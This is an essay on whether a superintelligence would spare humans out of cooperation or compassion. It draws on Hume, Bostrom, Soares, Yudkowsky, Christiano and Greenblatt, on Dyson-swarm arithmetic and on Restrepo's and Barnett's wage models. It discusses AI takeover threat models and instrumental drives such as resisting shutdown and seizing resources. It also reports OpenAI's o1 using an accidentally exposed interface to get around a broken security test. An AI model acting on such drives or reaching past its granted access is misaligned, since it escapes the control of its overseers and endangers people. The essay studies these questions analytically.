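# Whether Cooperation or Compassion Would Govern a Superintelligence's Treatment of Humans

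## The question and three possible answers

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. If one existed, people could not outthink it and probably could not overpower it, so how they fared would depend heavily on its reasons for treating them well. Writers on the subject have proposed two main kinds of reason. The system might benefit from treating people well because they have something it needs or fears, or it might care about them. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how far people could rely on either.

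### Hume's weak creatures

David Hume considered a version of this problem in which humans are the stronger party, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among people that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however great the provocation. Humanity, by which Hume meant a disinterested concern for the happiness of others, would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would place no restraint on people at all. The creatures could keep possessions only with people's permission, and people's "compassion and kindness" would be their only protection.

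Hume based this verdict on a theory of what justice is for. He thought that people keep rules of property and promising because the rules are useful, and he argued for this by imagining what would happen if the conditions that make them useful were removed one at a time. If everyone had unlimited food and clothing, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. If everyone cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, nobody would need to extract a promise. If the people of a besieged city were starving, they would seize whatever kept them alive. The case of the weak creatures removes another condition, which is that breaking the rules brings the strong some inconvenience. Without that inconvenience, rules against mistreating the creatures do nothing for the people who would have to keep them.

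Ivana Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads the passage as adding rough equality of power to Hume's other conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, finds it odd that Hume describes the creatures in terms that sound social (command, obedience, possession, tenure) yet denies that they form a society with humans, because he keeps that word for rough equals whose interests help settle the conventions.

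Humans could plausibly be in the weak position themselves. *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains why in its discussion of the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the phrase "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. One of these conditions is rough equality of power, which humans have because anyone can be hurt, everyone dies, and nobody can be in two places at once. None of these facts carries over straightforwardly to artificial agents, so such an agent might be able to cooperate with people on fair terms but have no need to.

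Hume thought that hardly any human being is wholly unmoved by the happiness or misery of others, but we can't assume the same of a machine that takes the human masters' place. His own examples suggest that even human masters may not be restrained by such feelings. In the paragraph after his discussion of the weak creatures, he remarks that the superiority of Europeans over the peoples they colonised tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Zagorac argues that humanity as Hume describes it protects the vulnerable too little in any case, because people may feel for everyone but seldom act for anyone outside a small circle, and Hume mostly treats acting for strangers as admirable rather than required.

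One of his examples points the other way. In many nations, he says, men denied women all property and kept them in near slavery, and together had the physical strength to continue. Yet women commonly broke up the men's alliance through persuasion and charm. So a group that looks powerless by one measure can still have leverage. Much of the modern debate is about whether humans would have any such leverage over a superintelligence, and for how long.

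### Cooperation, compassion and indifference

Cooperation means treating others well because their help, restraint or goodwill is worth having. Compassion means treating others well because their welfare matters to the agent in itself, even if they can offer nothing. An indifferent agent gives no weight to what happens to others, so unlike a malicious agent, it takes no satisfaction in harming them.

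Compassion and indifference are attitudes, while cooperation is a kind of conduct, so an indifferent agent may cooperate very well. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) bases his whole analysis in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* on such an agent. His superintelligence puts zero weight on human welfare. It wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc that humans own. Where humans can punish theft severely enough, it buys the zinc, and to an outside observer it would look like a law-abiding customer.

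To tell cooperation from compassion, we have to ask whether the agent would still treat humans well if, like Hume's creatures, they could offer nothing and threaten nothing. Suppose a farmer feeds and shelters a working horse until it goes lame. A farmer who goes on feeding it cares about the horse, while one who sells it for meat was only maintaining an asset. The two farmers may look alike while the horse can still work, so years of good behaviour by a machine that still needs people would show rather little about its motives.

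Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the same distinction into a small formal model. The AI's payoff is

$$u_A = (1-\alpha)\,G + \alpha\,u_H$$

where $G$ is how far the AI achieves its own goal, $u_H$ is how well humans do, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI cares about the human payoff. At $\alpha = 0$ the AI gives humans resources only to pay for what they supply. Mohseni calls a relationship that benefits both sides an "exchange mutualism" if it would still benefit both with $\alpha$ set to 0, and a "care mutualism" if it would not. (The number itself means little, as Mohseni says, because it depends on the units in which one measures the two payoffs.)

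Hume asks whether kindness is enough when the weak are not useful, while Mohseni asks whether usefulness is enough without kindness. Both can be enough in the same relationship, as with a farmer's horse that is useful and also loved. Mohseni's definition counts that relationship as exchange, even though the farmer cares about the horse. An AI system that people could trust for both reasons would be safer than one they could trust for only one, so it would be a mistake to treat kindness and usefulness as rivals except when one of them fails.

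Two awkward cases remain. An agent might treat people well because it follows a rule, such as keeping its promises or obeying the law, without caring how anyone's life goes. Such an agent would pass Hume's test without compassion. The rule would protect weak people much as compassion would, and because they could not enforce it, their protection would likewise depend on what the agent wanted. An agent might also spare humans to please another powerful party. This is cooperation with that party, and it would protect humans only as long as the party's goodwill was worth having and depended on how humans fared.

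### Why intelligence alone does not settle the matter

A superintelligence could be a single mind or a group of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. More generally, a collective intelligence is any group of humans, machines or both that solves problems better together than its members do separately. It is harder to state the question of how a collective treats people, because some of those people may belong to it.

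Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. Thompson quotes Leonard Dung's narrower definition, in which the aim is to build AI whose goals conform to what its designers want. A system could match its owners' wishes exactly and treat everyone else however the owners pleased, so alignment with some group of people does not amount to compassion for humanity. Designers might still aim for compassion. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, holds that AI will end up replacing humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

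Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot assume a sufficiently intelligent system would become compassionate without anyone trying to make it so. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal the agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant agent could, for instance, want only to calculate ever more digits of pi. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends the agent pursues.

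The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom also thought that a pi-calculating mind would probably be easier to build than a benevolent one, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which he made in 2012, before developers trained their leading systems on enormous quantities of human writing. The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but doesn't depend on it. According to Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?*, philosophers in Kant's tradition hold that knowledge would make rational beings' desires converge. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

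According to the instrumental convergence thesis, superintelligent agents would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, even if their final goals varied this freely. Their behaviour would be predictable in that respect. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to get them. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

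*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, is sceptical of these drives. The scepticism is right for ordinary chess programs, which search only through board positions and so don't consider whether they might be unplugged. But Omohundro's claim was about sufficiently powerful systems that choose among actions in the world, and such a system would take the possibility of being unplugged into account when planning. How strongly any given system would show these drives is an open question that the chess example cannot settle.

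Bostrom's account of resources also bears on Hume's case of abundance, in which justice has no use because there is plenty for everybody. A superintelligence that produced a great deal might still compete with people for resources, because whether there is plenty depends on how much the parties want, and Bostrom argues that even a modest-looking goal can absorb resources without limit. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use whatever else it could get to keep checking that there really were 32. This argument applies only if the agent can use the extra resources without giving up anything it values more, and Bostrom allows that an agent with no easy way to expand, or with rivals of similar strength, might find expansion not worth it.

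In the same paper, Bostrom warns that cooperation could end suddenly. He grants that people might arrange things so that the pi-calculating agent gets the most digits by promoting human welfare. But if circumstances changed and the agent expected more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate, its behavior would change at once. Its goals would be the same as before, so people watching for a change in them would get no warning.

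### Four outcomes

"Treating humans well" can mean at least four different things, and writers who disagree about the prospects for humanity are sometimes answering different questions.

Survival is the least demanding, requiring only that humans continue to exist. Even this is ambiguous, because the species could survive as a few thousand people in an enclosure after nearly everyone now alive had died.

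Welfare is how good people's lives are, and judging whether AI makes them better or worse off requires a baseline. Mohseni uses life before AI, and points out that a bargain can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. This is because bargaining protects a party only from doing worse than it would if the talks failed. If humans would lose land and energy to the machines without a deal, even a rather bad deal will look worth taking.

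Self-government is people's power to run their own affairs. Samuel Butler separated it from welfare in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would come to stand to humans as humans stand to horses and dogs. Machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them for building, feeding and repair, and people would "probably" be better off domesticated than in their present wild state. Butler then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. However seriously he meant this, his objection cannot have been to the standard of living. His reason for expecting kindness rested entirely on cooperation, and he recognized that the machines' dependence would last only until they could reproduce without human help.

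The fourth outcome is humanity's share of the long-term future, including the very large resources beyond the Earth. Bostrom describes self-reproducing probes that could spread at some fraction of the speed of light, for little more than the price of launching the first one, until the expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach. Someone who cares mainly about people now living may not mind much who gets the distant galaxies, but for anyone who gives weight to all the people who might live later, most of what is at stake could be there.

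An argument for one of these outcomes may not support the others. Thompson considers a superintelligence that has no rivals and rules over humans who cannot escape. He argues that, if it is patient enough, it will behave as a "rational autocrat" and take only part of their output each year, because people with nothing left produce nothing more to take. If he is right, humanity survives and people keep some of what they make, though Thompson accepts that they do worse than they would if they could flee to a rival or punish theft. But they do not govern themselves, and nothing in the argument implies that the autocrat would leave them any of the wider universe, such as the hundred billion or more other stars in the Milky Way. Its interest in what people produce on Earth gives it no reason to hold back elsewhere.

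Thompson counts this as avoiding catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, whose work on AI risk Thompson cites, treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. They could therefore classify the autocrat's world differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

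## What would happen to humans under an indifferent superintelligence

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent superintelligence would wipe out all life that began on Earth rather than leave people alone, because it would have other uses for the matter that life is made of and the resources it depends on.

### Soares's argument

A superintelligence could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't redone the calculation in years. The extra energy could speed up the machine's thinking or the building of its space probes, and probes that left sooner would get to more galaxies before the universe's expansion put them out of reach.

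Soares argues that a superintelligence would take the biosphere's energy even though the Sun and the asteroids offer vastly more, because it doesn't have to choose between them. It would do so as long as the biosphere holds more energy than the machine must spend to get it.

An indifferent superintelligence would presumably also take the sunlight. Soares expects it to enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most or all of a star's light, or to pull the Sun apart. Earth would then freeze, even if the superintelligence had never touched a plant or an animal.

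Finally, people who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them while they tried to evade detection.

This fear of a rival seems to be the weakest of his reasons once the machine is firmly in control, though it makes more sense early on, when the machine might still lose. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied to Soares's post that several superintelligent police per person would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. Another reader suggested that the machine could just destroy human technology, since eight billion people without computers would not build a superintelligence soon, but noted that most of them would probably starve.

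The argument assumes that the superintelligence is completely indifferent to humans. Soares accepted in the discussion that the argument alone can't show that AI will probably kill everyone, because he would also need to show that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He believes this is unlikely but doesn't argue for it there. He also assumes that more resources would help the machine achieve its goals and that nobody can stop it.

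Some of his critics accept the argument on those terms. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers human extinction unlikely even if AI systems seize power. But he agrees that everyone would die if the systems had effectively all the power, did not care about people, and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. He disputes how strong the systems' reason to spare people would have to be, which depends on how much they would have to give up to do so.

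### The price of Earth's sunlight

People who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone often argue that it would have little reason to bother with one small planet when it could use the rest of the solar system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answered them in a 2024 essay by putting a price on Earth's sunlight.

By the time sunlight has travelled a distance $d$, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. Earth, with radius $R$, blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$. So the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is

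$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2}$$

With $R$ at about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and $d$ at about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little less than half a billionth.

Yudkowsky compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods magnate with a fortune of about 170 billion dollars. The same fraction of that fortune is 77 dollars, and Arnault will not send a stranger 77 dollars merely because he can afford to. Even if he spent his money at random, 77 dollars at a time, he would run out before making three billion payments. There are many more things than that to spend 77 dollars on, so he would be unlikely to choose any particular one.

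The Arnault analogy does refute the argument from size. An agent with no interest in Earth loses a little by sparing it and gains nothing, however large its other holdings are. Yudkowsky says he meant the analogy only to make this point, and it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would take an interest in Earth. Arnault does give money to causes he cares about. One reader put the total at around 100 million dollars, more than a million times the sum in the analogy. The small size of the loss would make no difference to a completely indifferent machine, but it could matter a great deal if the machine cared even slightly, a possibility discussed in a later section.

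### Collectors around the Sun

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might capture the Sun's output. They wanted to show how few resources a civilisation would need to send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have arrived here. They were not writing about hostile machines.

Their Dyson sphere is a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Thin mirrors focus sunlight onto heat engines. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use a tenth of the available power to launch material into space. They take five years to turn each batch into collectors and put them in place. The new collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up.

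On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little as long as each round of collectors provides enough power to build a larger one. They assume that machines can do all the work without people, but their plan doesn't require microscopic robots or new physics.

Half of Mercury's mass would provide enough material for mirrors to cover a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, at nearly four kilograms per square metre. Earth orbits outside that sphere and would go dark, with most of the dimming in the last few years of construction. The collectors' waste heat would still provide some warmth, but it would reach Earth as infrared, which crops can't use to grow.

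The hole that Yudkowsky imagines the builder leaving for Earth would have to be larger than his fraction suggests, because the Sun is not a point. Seen from Earth, the Sun is about half a degree wide, and no collector may block any part of it. At Mercury's distance, the hole would need a radius of roughly 430,000 kilometres, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Arnault's 77 dollars would become 2.3 million. The builder could recover most of the difference by putting more collectors further out to catch light that passes through the hole but would miss Earth. Half a billionth of the Sun's light is therefore the least the builder could give up to keep Earth lit, and a simple design would give up more.

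The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun, while the collectors, on their own faster orbits, kept drifting across it. It might seem easier to leave a permanent empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, a band as wide as Earth would take up $R/d$ of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. (The Sun's real width raises this to about 0.7%.)

But collectors in ordinary orbits can't leave such a band empty. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre. Two such planes always meet in a line, so a collector that doesn't stay in Earth's orbital plane must cross it twice on every circuit. To keep Earth lit, collectors would have to dodge, or turn edge-on for the few hours when they were in the way. This needn't take many resources, since Armstrong and Sandberg already expect small course corrections to prevent collisions. But it would have to continue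 for as long as the swarm existed, and an indifferent machine would have no reason to keep doing it.

Heat is another problem. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, two thirds of the captured power leaves as waste heat. Earth would receive its share of that heat on top of normal sunlight and become dangerously hot unless the builder directed the heat away from Earth.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found a similar problem with a swarm made of solar panels. Only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could keep the panels cool enough to work efficiently and let life on Earth continue, and even that would warm the planet. A complete sphere would raise Earth's temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would warm Earth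 by less than 3 °C but generate only 4% of the Sun's power. The supply of silicon also limits that design, so we can't attribute all of the missing 96% to sparing Earth. Still, a builder restricted to solar panels might have to give up far more than half a billionth of the Sun's power to spare Earth.

### The cost of delay

These figures are all shares of one star's output. The visible universe has about 5 × 10²² stars, so for a machine that aims to spread through it, giving up even the whole Sun would be a trivial loss. It would lose more by delaying, because more distant galaxies move out of reach every month it spends being careful with Earth.

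In a long reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the by-products of rapid industry would ruin Earth's climate. He thinks this is more important and easier to believe than death by Dyson sphere. A rough calculation supports him. Human civilisation uses about one ten-thousandth as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. After ten doublings it would use about a tenth, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C. A machine with the goal of expanding as fast as possible would have little reason to stop growing at that point.

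Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". He estimates that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Greenblatt similarly expects that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach.

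Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows his working, but Armstrong and Sandberg's figures can be used to check their estimates. A probe that left today at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light years away. Leaving a year later would shorten its reach by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable volume lost is about three parts in 13 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A month's delay would lose about a twelfth of that, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is within Christiano's range and below Greenblatt's limit. This calculation checks only how much a month's delay would lose. The claim that a month would be enough is still a guess about how machine industry would grow.

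The fuel in the biosphere is worth far less, and Christiano calls it a rounding error. If the figure Soares recalls is right for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would release as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which is less than the Sun emits in all directions in a thousandth of a second.

Sparing humans need not mean sparing Earth. Greenblatt ranks three ways of doing it by cost:

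- Keeping Earth intact is the most expensive, though he thinks it would still probably cost less than a billionth of the total.
- Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans would be cheaper.
- Scanning people's brains and running them on computers as "uploads" might cost about a trillionth, or less.

By Yudkowsky's figures, a shelter might need little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food and making air would take much more. One reader of his essay observed that if machines were taking Earth apart, the air, food and safe environment that people now find around them would have to be manufactured, which would take a lot of resources.

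The options that use fewer resources also give people less. Sheltered humans would survive, but they would have lost their planet and would depend on the machine for air. People disagree about whether an upload is the same person, and Greenblatt counts uploading as a death if the person would not have accepted it on reflection. A machine trying to preserve "humans" with as few resources as possible might choose an option that many humans would regard as extinction.

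An AI might also lose much more by sparing humans than these estimates suggest. If it were impatient, a month's delay might matter far more to it than the few galaxies the delay put out of reach. Several AI systems might also be racing one another. A few days' delay would barely change the total resources available to them, but a system that got ahead by a few days might take a much larger share. Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In a close enough race, even a system that mildly preferred to spare people might decide against it to avoid falling behind.

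### An AI that wants little

If a superintelligence wanted only a few gigawatts, the resources it gave up to spare humans would hardly matter. Yudkowsky replies that companies would not settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he doesn't think a system that gives up easily could do that.

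He cites OpenAI's o1 model as an early sign. In a 2024 security test, the model had to break into a program and read hidden text, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

The model persisted in the task it had been given. Nothing in the episode suggests that it had any goal beyond obtaining the hidden text, so the episode is weak evidence that such systems will try to take the Sun.

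Yudkowsky also points to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn, and argues that a version that let a few pawns go would be no simpler to build. A reader responded with HexHex, a program for the board game Hex that was trained only to win. Once it is winning, it takes longer than necessary to finish, and its developers' attempts to make it win faster either had no effect or made it play worse. So a strong player can be careless about everything except its goal. But HexHex loses nothing by playing this way, because a slow win counts as much as a fast one. An agent with a goal that more energy could always advance slightly would lose something by wasting energy, and Yudkowsky expects a mind with many goals to have at least one of this kind.

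He adds that even an agent that started out lazy might not stay lazy. If it could build an energetic servant to do its work, that might be the option requiring the least effort.

The commercial reply seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on how any one mind works. If nine superintelligences out of ten were content with very little, the tenth could still use up the sunlight. Greenblatt likewise expects a fast expansion if even some powerful AI systems want one, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. Modest AI systems would protect people only if every powerful system were modest, or if the modest ones also had a motive to restrain the rest.

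### Species that ignore one another

Most species have little to do with most others, and people ignore the great majority of living things, nearly all of which are weaker than they are. This might seem reassuring, because if the strong usually ignore the weak, perhaps a superintelligence would ignore us.

But many of the creatures that people ignore live where people have nothing to build or grow. The better comparison is with creatures whose homes people wanted. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of frogs, which lost much of their habitat when people turned it into farmland. Farmers could do this without disliking frogs, because they wanted the land and didn't consider what would happen to the frogs. Yudkowsky himself mentions the Europeans who took land from Native Americans. They knew people lived there, but they wanted the land more than they wanted its owners as trading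 partners.

Many frogs have survived the spread of farming, since farms cover only part of the land and a frog that loses one pond may find another. Some animals, such as rats and pigeons, even do well in places built for people. A weaker species doesn't always die out when a stronger one spreads, and humans might similarly survive at the edges of a machine economy, but the machines would have to leave some part of the world warm, lit and breathable. Farming leaves the sunlight and air much as they were, whereas the industry Christiano describes would heat the whole planet and the swarm Armstrong and Sandberg describe would darken it.

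The overlap would also be greatest at the start, when the machine's computers, power stations and factories were all on Earth, among people. It might later move its industry into space, where there is more sunlight and no weather. That would relieve the pressure on Earth's land and air, but a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could still block Earth's sunlight from some 90 million kilometres away.

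## Whether a superintelligence would gain from trading with humans

An indifferent superintelligence might still leave people alone if it gained more by trading with them than by pushing them aside. The principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, gives economists a reason to think it could. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

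### Hotdogs and buns

In his essay on Earth's sunlight, Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes, and both countries gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. In Yudkowsky's example, they trade at two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Sylvania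 makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Trading saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

The example counts only labour and assumes that the people of Sylvania will survive, with somewhere to live and something to eat. Suppose that Freedonia could drive them out and use their land and energy itself. If the extra land made Freedonia's own workers just over 4% more productive, Freedonia would save more than the one hour it saves by trading. The best price Sylvania could offer without losing from the trade is 1.5 buns per hotdog, which would save Freedonia four hours. Freedonia would still prefer the land if it raised productivity by more than about 18%.

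### The upkeep condition

For trade to protect people from a machine that could take whatever it wanted, what they produce for it must be worth more to it than what it could make from the resources that sustain them. If $v$ is the value to the machine of what people supply, $R$ is the land and energy they live on, and $m(R)$ is what the machine could make from $R$, the condition is

$$v > m(R)$$

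Any cost of taking the resources, such as a fight or a fine, would make the condition easier to meet.

Yudkowsky doubts that humans could offer a superintelligence enough to buy sunlight from it. He compares this hope to a plan to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might even get $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if humans could turn a patch of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

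Human help might even leave a superintelligence worse off. One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's essay imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler works for free, but an adult has to supervise and may have to throw the dinner away. Similarly, a superintelligence might be better off doing everything itself than explaining tasks to people, waiting for them and checking their work.

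If people did meet the condition, the machine would have a reason to keep its workers alive. That would not give it a reason to pay them well, since a machine that could seize their land could perhaps also force them to work. The condition could also hold for only some people, and a machine that valued people only for their work would have little reason to feed those too old or ill to work.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

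In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out how much human labour would be worth to an economy in which computers could do everything. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computing power, though some jobs might need so much that nobody automates them.

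He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy can't grow indefinitely without, unless its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is everything else, which might include hospitality, crafts, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics. People may value these things, but the economy could keep growing even if their supply didn't.

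Restrepo explains why machines would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even if comparative advantage at first left some kinds to people. The number of machines would keep growing while the number of people stayed fixed, so the work left to people would hold up everything else, and it would become worthwhile to put machines on that work too. This is consistent with the textbook version of Ricardo's theory, in which a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods and so set their relative price.

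Once machines do all kinds of bottleneck work, a worker is worth the computing power that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

$$Y = p\left(Q + \sum_s r_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is the total computing power, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $r_s$ is the computing power it would take to replace one of them in their hardest task, and $p$ is the output from one unit of computing power. People and computers are simply added together. A person with skill $s$ earns $p\,r_s$, the cost of the computing power that could replace them. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than that, because at any higher wage it would pay to automate them.

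Labour's share of total income is then

$$\frac{\sum_s r_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s r_s H_s}$$

and it falls towards zero as $Q$ grows. To show how far it could fall, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could in the long run reach 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

On the same figures, this seems a long way off. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, thousands of times less than even the low estimate for eight billion brains. By his formula, labour's share could stay above half until computing power has grown at least 8,000-fold.

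Workers' share of income could shrink toward zero without leaving them poor. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If the AGI economy employs them instead, their work must be worth at least that much to it. But the argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is also scarce, people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for these resources. He expects AGI to increase the supply of both.

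The number of people in his model is fixed, and keeping them alive takes no resources that the economy could use. Suppose instead that the resources sustaining one person could run $e$ units of computing power. The economy would then gain $p(r_s - e)$ by keeping that person alive, which is positive only if $r_s$ is greater than $e$, the same upkeep condition as before.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how closely matched people and AI are in their use of land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Sunlight on that area averages about 400 kilowatts, from which ordinary solar panels could produce about 80 kilowatts of electricity. Current AI chips perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each kilowatt, so the land that feeds one person could power nearly 10¹⁷ operations per second. That figure falls within Restrepo's range for a brain. The calculation leaves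 out the cost of the panels and chips, which is large today, and nobody knows how much computing power it would take to replace a person. But better chips would raise $e$ and better software would lower $r_s$, and both changes would make people less competitive. The best way for people to offset them would be to grow food on less land.

### The discussants' objections

In *Discussion*, published alongside Restrepo's chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether people and computing power would be the only limits on growth. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the Henry Thompson who modelled the paperclip maker.) Rare earth minerals, for example, might still hold the economy back, so AGI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

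They are also much less certain that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation, but today's workers would start from partial automation. Past automation lowered wages when it mostly took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AGI companies might also gain so much political power that workers no longer received what their work was worth.

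Their other objections concern the growth of computing power, which Restrepo assumes. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues think these chips face the same physical limits. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

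If computing power grew more slowly, human work would stay valuable for longer. That wouldn't protect people once their work lost its value, and the objections about scarce materials and political power suggest they could end up worse off than Restrepo expects.

### Wages below the cost of food

Matthew Barnett builds his argument on the scarce resources that Restrepo mostly sets aside. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by a research organisation that studies trends in AI, he uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

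$$Y = A\,L^a K^b T^c \qquad (a+b+c=1)$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and railways, $T$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. If AGI can do any job, every new AGI system adds to $L$.

In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output. If labour, capital and land all doubled, wages would stay the same. But the supply of land is fixed, and if only labour and capital double, the wage is multiplied by $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is land's share of output. If $c$ is 0.1, each doubling would cut wages by about 7%, and ten doublings would halve them.

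Better technology raises wages, and since the Industrial Revolution it has raised them more than population growth has lowered them. Barnett thinks AGI could speed up technology enough for wages to keep rising for many years. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, adding machines would lower wages.

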